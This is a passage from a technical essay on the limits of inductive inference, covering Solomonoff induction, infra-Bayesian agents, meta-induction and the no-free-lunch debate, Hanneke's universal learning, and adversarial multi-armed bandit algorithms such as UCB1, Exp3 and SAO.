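No algorithm can compute M. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x, and in general no algorithm can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print something later. A device that could tell is called a halting oracle. As Diffractor and Vanessa point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, running Solomonoff induction takes such an oracle, yet none of its hypotheses contains one. (Diffractor is the pen name of Alexander Appel, and Vanessa is the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy.)

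A world that contains M is therefore outside M's own class. In Putnam's construction, for example, the world always produces whichever bit M gives the lower probability, so M never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. This doesn't contradict the error bound, because no program generates that sequence.

Nobody can build such a world, but learners that do run on computers have a similar problem. A learner can only consider hypotheses that it has enough compute to evaluate, and modeling a world that contains the learner, or rivals as powerful as it is, takes more compute than it has. For example, if drivers change their routes after reading a traffic forecast, a full model of the traffic must include the forecaster. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes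 from some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If it doesn't, and both players use strategies that do this well, at least one of them faces an opponent outside their hypotheses.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to widen the class again in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering borderline questions at random. They use the oracle to construct agents whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like themselves, so that the agents can predict one another consistently. But the oracle is uncomputable too, and Kosoy and Pathak still regard finding a general and natural class of this sort as an open problem.

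### Wei Dai's two arguments

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, the cryptographer Wei Dai argues that any formal prior, not only one over programs, excludes something people can describe. His first argument uses Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. A broader version of Solomonoff induction could weight hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in a rich logical language. If an alien arrived with a device and said that it decides the truth of every sentence in that language, the prior would give this claim a probability of zero, because the language can't describe such a device. A person would give it some small positive probability.

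The second argument is based on Berry's paradox. For any prior P and an extremely small number ε, "the smallest integer to which P gives a probability below ε" is a short description of that integer. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore give the integer a much larger probability. Since P does not, it isn't universal.

A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction would not count the phrase as a description, because nobody could compute the integer from it. Dai answered that this was the fault he had in mind, because nobody can be sure that physics rules out a machine that finds the integer. Another commenter suggested redefining "computable" to include whatever such a machine outputs, if one existed. Dai's argument also applies to the new prior this would give, with a different integer.

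A third objection was that the alien's device is inconceivable, so its probability should be zero. If it could answer every question about the universe, someone could ask it whether it was about to answer "no". Dai replied that his device answers questions only about a particular logic, which is simpler than the universe containing the device. The commenter then proposed a substitute that the agent could describe, a device that reports which sentences hold in every set of a given set theory. Dai found a sentence on which the two devices would disagree. By then both said the mathematics was beyond their expertise, and they did not settle the question.

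Dai also asked whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice, even with beliefs that people would consider wrong. For prediction, the answer depends on how well it performs in worlds that no program generates.

### Convergence or computability

Before that, there is a problem with using M at all. Critics make two standard complaints about it, and the usual replies conflict.

One complaint about M is that program length depends on the choice of universal machine. On some machines, "ten zeros and then ones forever" has a shorter program than "zeros forever", so a predictor based on one of them may expect a one after ten zeros. The usual reply is that all versions of M almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. The other complaint is that nobody can run M. The usual reply is that people can run approximations, for instance by limiting how long they search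 for programs.

But approximations need not converge with one another. For any computable prior, Putnam's construction produces a computable infinite sequence to which the prior gives probability zero. Every approximation therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different ones. If the first allows a sequence that the second rules out, the first must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be an assumption about the world that Solomonoff induction was meant to do without.

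A physical machine can act only on what it computes. A defender can say that the machine's real prior is M and that the approximations only help to report it, but it is hard to see what would make this true. The choice is therefore between a predictor with universal convergence that nobody can run and a runnable one with blind spots.

The second option can still be useful. Context tree weighting, one of the approximations Rathmanner and Hutter discuss, mixes all the models of a certain type that predict the next bit from at most the last d bits. It gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions and computes the entire mixture efficiently. With d = 20, it cannot learn a rule that depends on the bit thirty places back. Its guarantee is relative to a model, like the guarantees Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend.

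### How the predictor degrades

If someone could run M itself, it would degrade gracefully in one respect. Rathmanner and Hutter show that its expected log-loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's program, even if the world is uncomputable. For example, suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule is a short program that will learn the bias, so M will do nearly as well as Laplace's rule.

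The same result limits the damage in the world built to defeat M. There M loses at least one bit of log-loss on every bit of data, so no computable predictor can do better than coin-tossing by more than a fixed total. M fails in that world, but so does every computable rival. (The comparison gives each rival the same data. If the world reacts to forecasts, a rival might have faced different data.)

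A bound on total loss gives little information about which bits M predicts well. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may follow no program. M could achieve a low total loss by guessing the odd bits better than chance while still making mistakes on the even ones, so the bound doesn't settle whether M learns the obvious pattern, a question that had been open for six years.

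The answer depends on whether M is normalised. Some programs stop printing or loop forever, so M assigns some probability to the sequence ending, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff's normalised version divides both by their sum. If M gives the correct bit 0.30, the wrong bit 0.01 and an ending 0.69, the normalised version gives the correct bit about 0.97. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised version's probability for the correct even bit always approaches 1. More generally, if some computable rule correctly predicts certain bits and makes no prediction elsewhere, the normalised version will learn to predict those bits.

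The proof considers the programs that print a wrong bit where the rule makes a prediction. Since the rule is computable, a machine can detect the mistake and halt there. Each of these programs then marks its own end, and an earlier theorem shows that the total weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with M.

Without normalisation, M's probability for the correct even bit may not converge to 1. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence on which it fails to converge because M repeatedly assigns a large probability to the data ending immediately. Choosing whichever bit M gives the higher probability would still predict the even bits correctly in the long run.

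This is a useful form of graceful degradation, because the normalised predictor learns the regular part of a world even when the rest lies outside its class. For example, it can learn to label images that no simple process generates. However, the theorem covers only rules without exceptions, and it gives no rate of learning, so there is no counterpart to the figure of 693.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

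Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for worlds that a reasoner can describe only in part. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can compute all their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. In its simplest form it is a credal set, which is a closed set of probability distributions that is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the distributions in the set.

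With a single uncertain event, the set is an interval. Suppose the probability of drawing a red ball lies between 0.30 and 0.45. Under the rule in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is red is worth 30, and a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is not red is worth 55. Together the tickets are worth 100, because one of them is sure to pay.

For the copied bits, the hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which each even bit equals its predecessor. Before each bit, the agent may pass or bet, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Betting that an even bit will equal its predecessor wins 1 under every distribution in the set, so the agent bets. For an odd bit, the set includes distributions that make a 0 certain and others that make a 1 certain. Either bet has a worst case of −1, so the agent passes. Over a hundred bits, it is sure to win 50, with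 a coverage of 50 percent. A Bayesian who also bet on forecasts of the odd bits would lose those 50 if every forecast were wrong.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), host Daniel Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the credal set. Kosoy first answered that it is unclear how to do so when the space has infinitely many dimensions. Even where an average exists, it adds beliefs that the hypothesis didn't contain. If the average treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, the agent will be about 97 percent sure that fewer than 60 of the next 100 odd bits are ones, even though the credal set guarantees nothing about how many will be.

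An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many such sets, and it can learn a regularity if the world lies inside one of them. Updating is harder than in the Bayesian case. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, Copy, the agent gets 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In the other, Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent will say "tails" on seeing tails. Before the toss, its expected rewards are:

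| What it plans to say on seeing heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The best plan is to say "tails" either way. But if the agent sees heads and only updates each environment, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it no longer has a reason to follow the plan. To fix this, the agent must also keep track of the expected reward from the branch that did not happen, which is 0.50 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses include this reward as an offset alongside the probabilities, so the agent keeps to its plan.

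The framework also covers some worlds that respond to the agent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts money in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent chose correctly at every level of the predictor's accuracy. But it was given the accuracy and the payoffs, so the experiment did not test its ability to learn.

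### What the agent can guarantee

Recent theorems concern agents that choose an action in each of T rounds and observe the result. They measure regret against an unusual benchmark, the best reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in the worst case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that regret need grow only in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, in two settings. One has linear rewards and constraints, and the other is a form of reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where the previous rate was T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, regret would be 1,000 at the new rate and 10,000 at the previous one. The benchmark is weaker than the best action in hindsight, but for some problems in the second setting, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially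 with the length of an episode.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are too inefficient to run on large problems. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a linear case with help from the language model GPT-6 Astra, which improved their rate from T^(2/3) to √T. Their learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each action. It picks the action with the best worst case, counting outcomes outside the guess as possible but penalized, then repeats that action and tracks the average result. If the average strays too far from the guess for the number of rounds played, the learner widens the guess and chooses again.

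This is an applicability test with a fallback built into the algorithm, and it triggers only about log T times over T rounds. The learner may never discover everything the true hypothesis permits, but it only needs to learn about outcomes the environment produces. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small extensions are NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient algorithm for them. One extension lets the outcomes range over a simplex (a triangle generalized to higher dimensions) instead of a ball.

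### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that prepares for the worst may give up a lot of reward when the world is harmless, and Aryal and colleagues measured how much. Their agents chose repeatedly between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for either kind.

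| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster where the misinformed Bayesian did not, but in mostly safe worlds it had about a hundred times the regret of a well-informed Bayesian. Its regret of 39.6 came from choosing the worse option 99 times. The comparison also favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because the failing Bayesian's prior was wrong by a factor of 99. The regret figures imply that a wrong choice adds 9.6 to regret in a risky world and 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which option usually gave the higher reward would therefore avoid that option if the chance of a risky world were above 4 percent.

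In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knew only that one option's chance of paying lay between 0.3 and 0.7, that the other's lay between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both could change every round. It always chose the second option, even if the first kept paying more. They defend this as correct because an adversary could be making the first option look attractive.

Kosoy and Appel respond to the charge of pessimism by arguing that the worst case applies within each hypothesis, and that an agent can also have narrower hypotheses. Several hypotheses may be true of the same world. Appel and Kosoy show that an algorithm with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class includes the true hypothesis "the first option pays 70 percent of the time", the agent will learn to earn about 0.7 per round. The agent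 in the experiment had no such hypothesis, so it had nothing to learn.

That answers the objection when the class contains good narrow hypotheses and the agent is in a position to try them out. Someone still has to choose the class. A single miscopied bit refutes the hypothesis that even-numbered bits always copy their predecessors, because every distribution in that hypothesis's set assigns a miscopy probability zero. The agent could recover if its designer had also included the hypothesis that each even-numbered bit is a copy with probability at least 0.9, whatever came before.

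## Choosing among induction rules by their past success

Someone who can't settle on one hypothesis class can run several induction rules, track how well each predicts, and rely most on those that have done best. Gerhard Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, calls this meta-induction and uses it to answer Hume. The pool may include any method whose forecasts the learner can see, from Laplace's rule to astrology. Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "prediction with expert advice". They have proved that a suitable weighting of the methods does almost as well as the best one in the pool on every possible sequence of events.

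### Exponential weights

The simplest scheme is to copy whichever method has the best record so far, but this can do much worse than every method in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "always heads" and "always tails", the learner breaks ties in favour of heads, and the coin alternates, starting with tails. The learner guesses heads on the first toss and is wrong, which puts "always tails" ahead. It then guesses tails and is wrong again, which restores the tie. After 100 tosses it has made 100 errors, while each method has made 50.

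The exponential-weights algorithm instead shifts its reliance gradually from one method to another. In each round, each method has a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between its forecast and the outcome. With N methods and T rounds, the learner does the following:

1. Give every method a weight of 1, and set the learning rate η to √(8 ln N / T).
2. In each round, collect the methods' forecasts and predict their weighted average.
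3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss).
4. Return to step 2 for the next round.

The learner's regret then obeys

total loss of the learner − total loss of the best method ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most about 107 units more than the best method, or 0.011 per round. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so a million methods would raise it only to 263. With 10 methods and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.107 per round, so the guarantee is much weaker early on. In the coin example above, the learner's total loss over 100 tosses is about 53, compared with 50 for either method.

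The proof follows the total weight of the pool, which starts at N. This total can never fall below the weight of the best method alone, which is e^(−η × its total loss). But the total shrinks whenever the methods do badly. If their weighted average loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Putting the two limits together gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Raising η shrinks the first term, because the learner abandons bad methods sooner, but increases the second, because the learner overreacts to recent results. The value in step 1 makes the terms equal, at about 54 each in the example with 10,000 rounds. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can lower η over time, which roughly doubles the bound.

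Step 2 requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never greater than the same weighted average of their losses. Absolute and squared distance are both convex. A learner that must use a single method can draw one at random in proportion to the weights. The bound then applies to its expected loss, provided the outcome doesn't depend on the draw.

Bayesian updating has the same form. If the loss is log-loss and η is 1, step 3 multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, which is Bayes' rule, and a lower η gives SafeBayes's reduced likelihood. (Log-loss can exceed 1, so the bound above doesn't cover it.)

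The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. They may be random or follow a pattern that changes halfway, or an adversary who knows the algorithm may choose them. The learner therefore doesn't have to test whether its rule suits the world. The proof requires only that losses stay between 0 and 1, that every method gives a forecast in every round, and that the learner sees each outcome. The learner can check all three conditions from its own records.

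### An answer to Hume

Hume's dilemma rules out the argument that induction will work because it has worked so far. Someone who always bets against past patterns could argue just as circularly that this policy is due to succeed because it has always failed. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* describes Schurz's proposal as a refinement of an older pragmatic argument by Hans Reichenbach, who tried to show that induction is the best anyone can do, whether or not it succeeds. Reichenbach applied this argument to predicting events, where a clairvoyant might do better, while Schurz applies it to choosing among methods. If the clairvoyant's forecasts are available and are better, the weights will shift to them.

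Schurz argues first that the regret bound justifies meta-induction without any premise about the future, because the bound is a mathematical result. Second, ordinary scientific induction has done better so far than rivals such as divination, so meta-induction supports relying on it. This use of past success isn't circular, because the mathematics has already justified it. The conclusion is also weaker than the one Hume attacked. It is only that the learner will do about as well as the best available method, so if every available method does badly, the learner will too.

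That limitation matters on the alternating coin, where a learner with only "always heads" and "always tails" in its pool loses about 53 units in 100 tosses, although the sequence is perfectly predictable. Adding "alternate, starting with tails" to the pool guarantees a total loss of at most 7.4. Nothing in the algorithm's output indicates that such a method is missing.

In science the pool keeps growing as people think of new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in a second paper of the same title, argues that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. The theorem extends to growing pools only if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, if the pool contains all 2^T possible sequences of binary forecasts over T rounds, one of them will be perfect, but the bound allows a regret of 0.59 per round, which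 is worse than forecasting "one half" every time. The learner will forecast "one half" every time, because the sequences that match the record so far are evenly split about the next outcome. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, points out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over sequences would do the same.

A smaller extension of the pool keeps the regret per round low. Suppose the pool contains every strategy that switches up to ten times among ten methods over 10,000 rounds. For the strategies that switch exactly ten times, the bound gives a regret of about 712, or 0.07 per round, and including those with fewer switches hardly changes this.

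The bound also applies only to total losses. If the leading method has been right 10,000 times and fails on the next round, the learner will probably fail with it, and the guarantee will still hold because both their losses rise. According to Sterkenburg, the argument can justify sticking with induction for now, but it can't justify induction as a lasting method or a generalisation such as "all ravens are black". Schurz has replied with a meta-inductive method meant to justify generalisations too.

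In Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, one method has always forecast green, while another forecasts green up to tonight and blue from tomorrow. Their records are identical, so exponential weights divides its forecast for tomorrow equally between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives a reason to prefer green that doesn't depend on the record. Suppose emeralds are either all green or green up to some unknown date and blue afterwards. Someone who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears will end up with the right generalisation in every case, whereas someone who always expects the change to come next will never settle on "all green", even if it is true. But this result depends on which possibilities are considered, and for some other sets of possibilities the same reasoning favours the green-then-blue forecast.

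### Wolpert's objection

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, explains why the regret bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, despite seeming to conflict with them. Averaged over all sequences, meta-induction has the same expected error as any other rule. Its advantage appears only in what he calls head-to-head comparisons, which compare two methods' losses within each world. One method may do slightly worse than another in most worlds and far better in a few.

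The three mornings of oatmeal are enough to show this. Let the pool contain "always tasty" and "never tasty", and let the learner halve a method's weight after each error. The total losses are:

| Tasty mornings | Number of histories | Better method in the pool | "Always tasty" | Weighted learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.63 to 1.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.63 to 1.67 |
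| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.03 |
| Average over histories | | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The weighted learner has the same average loss as "always tasty", but its regret never exceeds 1.03, while the regret of "always tasty" can reach 3.

Wolpert doubts that this is a reason to be a meta-inductivist, since head-to-head differences don't matter under conventional Bayesian decision theory. He also observes that scientists consider few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation, so the guarantees have little bearing on scientific practice.

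Wolpert backs this up by comparing two ways of choosing a learning algorithm. Cross-validation picks the algorithm that best predicts data held back from it, and "anti-cross-validation" picks the one that predicts it worst. Suppose they choose between an algorithm that predicts the more common label in the data and one that predicts the rarer label. If every label in the world is the same, anti-cross-validation is always wrong about new cases. By the no-free-lunch theorem, there must be some other distribution over worlds under which it beats coin-tossing. The two procedures always make opposite predictions here, so cross-validation does worse than coin-tossing under that distribution. Wolpert concludes that no method is guaranteed to succeed in every case where some method does.

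Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the optimality theorem covers only methods whose forecasts the learner can see. In Wolpert's contest, cross-validation has no access to its rival's forecasts. A meta-inductivist with the rival in the pool would eventually do about as well as the rival wherever the rival is best. This answers the example, but it also shows how much the optimality result depends on access to other methods' forecasts.

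Schurz also argues that the equal averages depend on a uniform prior over sequences, even when nobody states one. Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he regards Wolpert's average over priors as a uniform prior over the priors themselves. He illustrates the point with an event whose probability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so that its expected probability is one half. This reasoning works for a single event, but for repeated tosses of one coin, a uniform prior over the bias leads to Laplace's rule, which learns from the record. Schurz's conclusion still holds for Wolpert's average, which covers every way of dividing probability among whole histories. In the oatmeal example, that average gives each of the eight histories a probability of 1/8.

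The uniform prior assigns probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods, even though that set is uncountable. Schurz thinks it is a mistake to exclude these worlds from the start, because intelligent prediction has a chance only in them. He admits that meta-induction incurs a small regret in the short run, but considers this acceptable in return for high success in regular worlds and protection against large losses elsewhere.

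Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Wolpert took Schurz to recommend a prior that treats all frequencies of heads as equally likely, and objected that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict that prior. Schurz answered that he recommends no particular prior, and that such priors express degrees of belief before any evidence and so are not claims about physical systems.

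Schurz is right that the bound needs no prior. But the bound is a reason to use meta-induction only for someone who wants to avoid falling far behind the best available method. Wolpert is right that the mathematics can't show that everyone should want this.

### Learning wherever learning is possible

Meta-induction aims to do about as well as the best method in a pool that someone has to supply. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, uses no such pool and looks for a single rule that succeeds on every data process where at least one rule could succeed.

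In Hanneke's setting, inputs arrive one after another from a process that may be random or fixed and may change over time. An unknown measurable function gives each input its label, without noise. (Requiring measurability excludes only pathological functions.) A rule is universally consistent under a process if its long-run average loss goes to zero with probability 1, whatever the labeling function is. A process permits universal learning if some rule, perhaps one designed for that process alone, is universally consistent under it. An optimistically universal rule is universally consistent under every process that permits universal learning, so if it isn't universally consistent under a given process, no other rule is either. Hanneke reasons that anyone who takes on a task has already assumed that it is possible, and may therefore rely on that assumption.

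Whether one exists depends on what the learner sees after its training examples. For bounded losses, the answers are:

| Setting | What the learner sees after training | Does an optimistically universal rule exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Nothing that can change its predictor | No, if the inputs are, say, real numbers |
| Self-adaptive | Later inputs, without labels | Yes |
| Online | Each later input, then its label | Yes |

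Hanneke proved the first two answers. Exactly the same processes permit learning in the inductive and self-adaptive settings, so each of these processes has an inductive rule that works for it. A single self-adaptive rule works for all of them, but no single inductive rule does. Few common methods adjust to the unlabelled inputs they meet after training, and Hanneke suggests that designers reconsider leaving this out.

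The processes are those that don't keep moving into new regions of the input space. More exactly, for any sequence of ever-smaller sets of inputs with no input common to all of them, the long-run share of inputs that fall in the sets must approach zero as the sets shrink. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, as does every stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

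More processes permit online learning than permit learning from labels that stop after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the first input appears once, a second input then appears twice, a third four times, with the count doubling for each new input. An online learner that memorises labels errs at most once per new input, so it makes at most 20 errors in the first million rounds. A learner that stops receiving labels after any fixed number of rounds will soon meet only inputs whose labels it has never seen.

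Hanneke showed that memorisation is optimistically universal online if there are only countably many possible inputs. He left the uncountable case open and later offered $5,000 for an answer in Euclidean space. *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) gives a rule that works there and far more generally. It is a small change to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest earlier one. The original rule isn't optimistically universal, because on some processes a few misleading inputs are repeatedly the nearest neighbour and cause an error each time. Blanchard's version deletes an input from memory once it has been the nearest neighbour twice.

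Blanchard also solved Hanneke's open problem of which processes permit universal online learning. For every way of dividing the possible inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions the process has visited by round T must grow more slowly than T. Hanneke had shown that this condition is necessary, since each region might have its own arbitrary label, which the learner can only guess on the first visit. Blanchard proved that it is also sufficient.

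If the loss from a single error has no upper limit, optimistically universal rules exist in all three settings. However, Blanchard notes that universal learning is then possible only for processes that visit a finite number of distinct inputs, so memorising them is enough. Later work changes what the learner has to predict. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022) drops the requirement that labels follow a fixed function, and *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) examines when such rules exist if the function comes from a restricted class.

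All these guarantees concern the limit. Blanchard's rule ensures that a learner's average loss will approach zero if the process permits this, but it provides no figure comparable to 107 for how long that will take.

### Why no test can tell whether learning is possible

A system with a fallback would benefit from knowing whether the process generating its data permits learning. One can't expect a definite answer after finitely many observations, but a method can reach the answers to many questions in the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ornithologist who believes that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up. Her belief will eventually be right and stay right, though she may never know that this has happened.

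Hanneke proved that no test can do even this much for learnability when there are infinitely many possible inputs. A test here is any procedure, possibly randomised, that takes the first n inputs and outputs "learnable" or "not learnable". It is consistent if, for every process, its probability of being right approaches 1 as n grows. In the infinite case, no consistent test exists in any of the three settings, for bounded or unbounded losses. If the number of possible inputs is finite, every process permits universal learning, so a test that always outputs "learnable" is consistent.

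The proof constructs a process to defeat any given test, much as Putnam did for prediction rules.

1. Repeat one input until the test answers "learnable" with a probability above one half.
2. Then supply a new input every round until the test answers "not learnable" with a probability above one half.
3. Return to step 1.

If the process gets stuck in step 1, it repeats one input forever and is learnable, but the test never comes to favour that answer. If it gets stuck in step 2, every further input is new and the process isn't learnable, but the test never comes to favour that answer either. If it never gets stuck, the test keeps switching between the two answers.

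Hanneke also mentions a shorter argument for inputs such as real numbers. Universal learning is possible when the inputs are independent random draws between 0 and 1, but not when they are a fixed list of distinct numbers, because some function labels the numbers on that list in a way that defeats the learner. A fixed list could look exactly like a series of random draws, so a test that uses only the numbers can't distinguish the two.

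The theorem therefore rules out a test that is eventually right about every process, but not tests that are right about many. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the learner works online. A process then permits universal learning if and only if, with probability 1, the number of distinct inputs divided by the number of rounds goes to zero. A test could answer "not learnable" whenever this ratio is above 10 percent. It would eventually stop giving that answer for any learnable process, and it would correctly identify every process whose ratio stays above 10 percent as not learnable. It would miss a process whose ratio settles at 5 percent, and Hanneke's construction would keep the ratio hovering around 10 percent.

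A learner can also measure how well a given predictor has done on the labels seen so far, which is easier. In online learning, this is enough to provide a fallback. Suppose the labels are 0 or 1 and the learner runs exponential weights over Blanchard's rule and a method that always predicts 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the better method by at most 59. The constant method loses 5,000, so the learner loses at most 5,059 even on a process where Blanchard's rule fails and could lose nearly 10,000 by itself. If the process permits learning and the learner lowers its learning rate η over time, its average loss still goes to zero.

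## A bandit algorithm that assumes chance until the evidence contradicts it

Exponential weights requires the result of every method in its pool in each round. But when a learner has to choose an action, it often observes only the result of that action. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't find out how the patient would have done on another. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each of n rounds, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward between 0 and 1, without observing the rewards the other arms would have given. The learner's regret is the total reward of the best single arm minus the learner's own total.

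The learner has to spend some rounds rechecking arms that look poor, because they may have been unlucky or may have improved since it last tried them. The number of rounds it needs depends on how the rewards are generated. A modest number of trials is enough to rank the arms if each arm's rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but if an adversary sets the rewards, past trials may not help predict the next round. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, built an algorithm that assumes random rewards, checks this assumption after every round, and switches to a more cautious rule if the rewards contradict it.

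### UCB1 and Exp3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 for random rewards. In round t it gives every arm the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / number of plays so far)

and plays the arm with the highest score. The square root is an allowance for bad luck. It shrinks as an arm collects plays, so the learner returns to an arm either because it has paid well or because it has few plays. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean reward and an inferior arm's. UCB1's regret is then at most about 8 ln n / Δ for each inferior arm. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, that comes to about 1,106 over a million rounds and only 1,474 over a hundred million.

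UCB1 makes no random choices, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out its next move. Suppose the adversary sets the rewards so that, in every round, the arm UCB1 is about to play pays 0 and the other arm pays 1. After a million rounds UCB1 has earned nothing, although always playing the better of the two arms would have earned at least 500,000. UCB1's regret against an adversary can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, n. Putnam's construction defeats prediction rules in the same way.

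*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents Exp3, a version of exponential weights designed for rewards of any kind. In each round, Exp3 draws one arm at random and estimates every arm's reward. For the arm it plays, the estimate is the observed reward divided by the probability of choosing that arm. For every other arm, the estimate is zero. If an arm gives a reward of 0.6 and Exp3 plays it 5 percent of the time, the estimate is 12 in one round out of twenty and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. Exp3 also picks an arm uniformly at random in a small share of rounds, because otherwise it could miss an arm that starts badly and improves.

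Exp3's expected regret is at most 2.63 √(nK ln K) for any rewards fixed in advance. With two arms, this is about 3,097 over a million rounds and 30,966 over a hundred million. The bound also holds for random rewards, but Exp3 does little better on them. Its uniform exploration makes it play each arm about 450 times in a million rounds and 4,500 times in a hundred million, even if one arm is obviously worse, so its regret still grows like √n.

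### Checking the rewards while playing

Bubeck and Slivkins call their algorithm SAO, for "Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal". It is simplest with two arms and an adversary who fixes all the rewards in advance. SAO keeps two estimates of each arm's average reward. The plain average is the mean of the rewards received from that arm. To compute the weighted average, SAO divides each reward from the arm by the probability of choosing the arm in that round, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the total number of rounds.

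If the rewards are random, both estimates should be close to the arm's true mean. If the rewards change over time, the plain average depends on when the learner happened to play the arm, while the weighted average estimates what the arm would have paid over all rounds. SAO works as follows, with C = 12 ln n as a margin for noise:

1. Play each arm with probability 1/2 until their weighted averages differ by at least 24C/√t, with a minimum number of rounds of order C². Let τ be the round in which this happens, and call the leading arm arm 1.
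2. In each later round t, play arm 2 with probability τ/(2t), and arm 1 otherwise.
3. After each of these rounds, check the conditions in the table.
4. If any condition fails, switch permanently to Exp3.P, a version of Exp3 that has low regret with high probability as well as on average.

| What SAO checks | Condition |
|---|---|
| Arm 1 still leads, by about as much as before | 8C/√τ ≤ weighted average of arm 1 − weighted average of arm 2 ≤ 40C/√τ |
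| Arm 1's two estimates agree | difference of at most 6C/√t |
| Arm 2's two estimates agree | difference of at most 6C/√τ |

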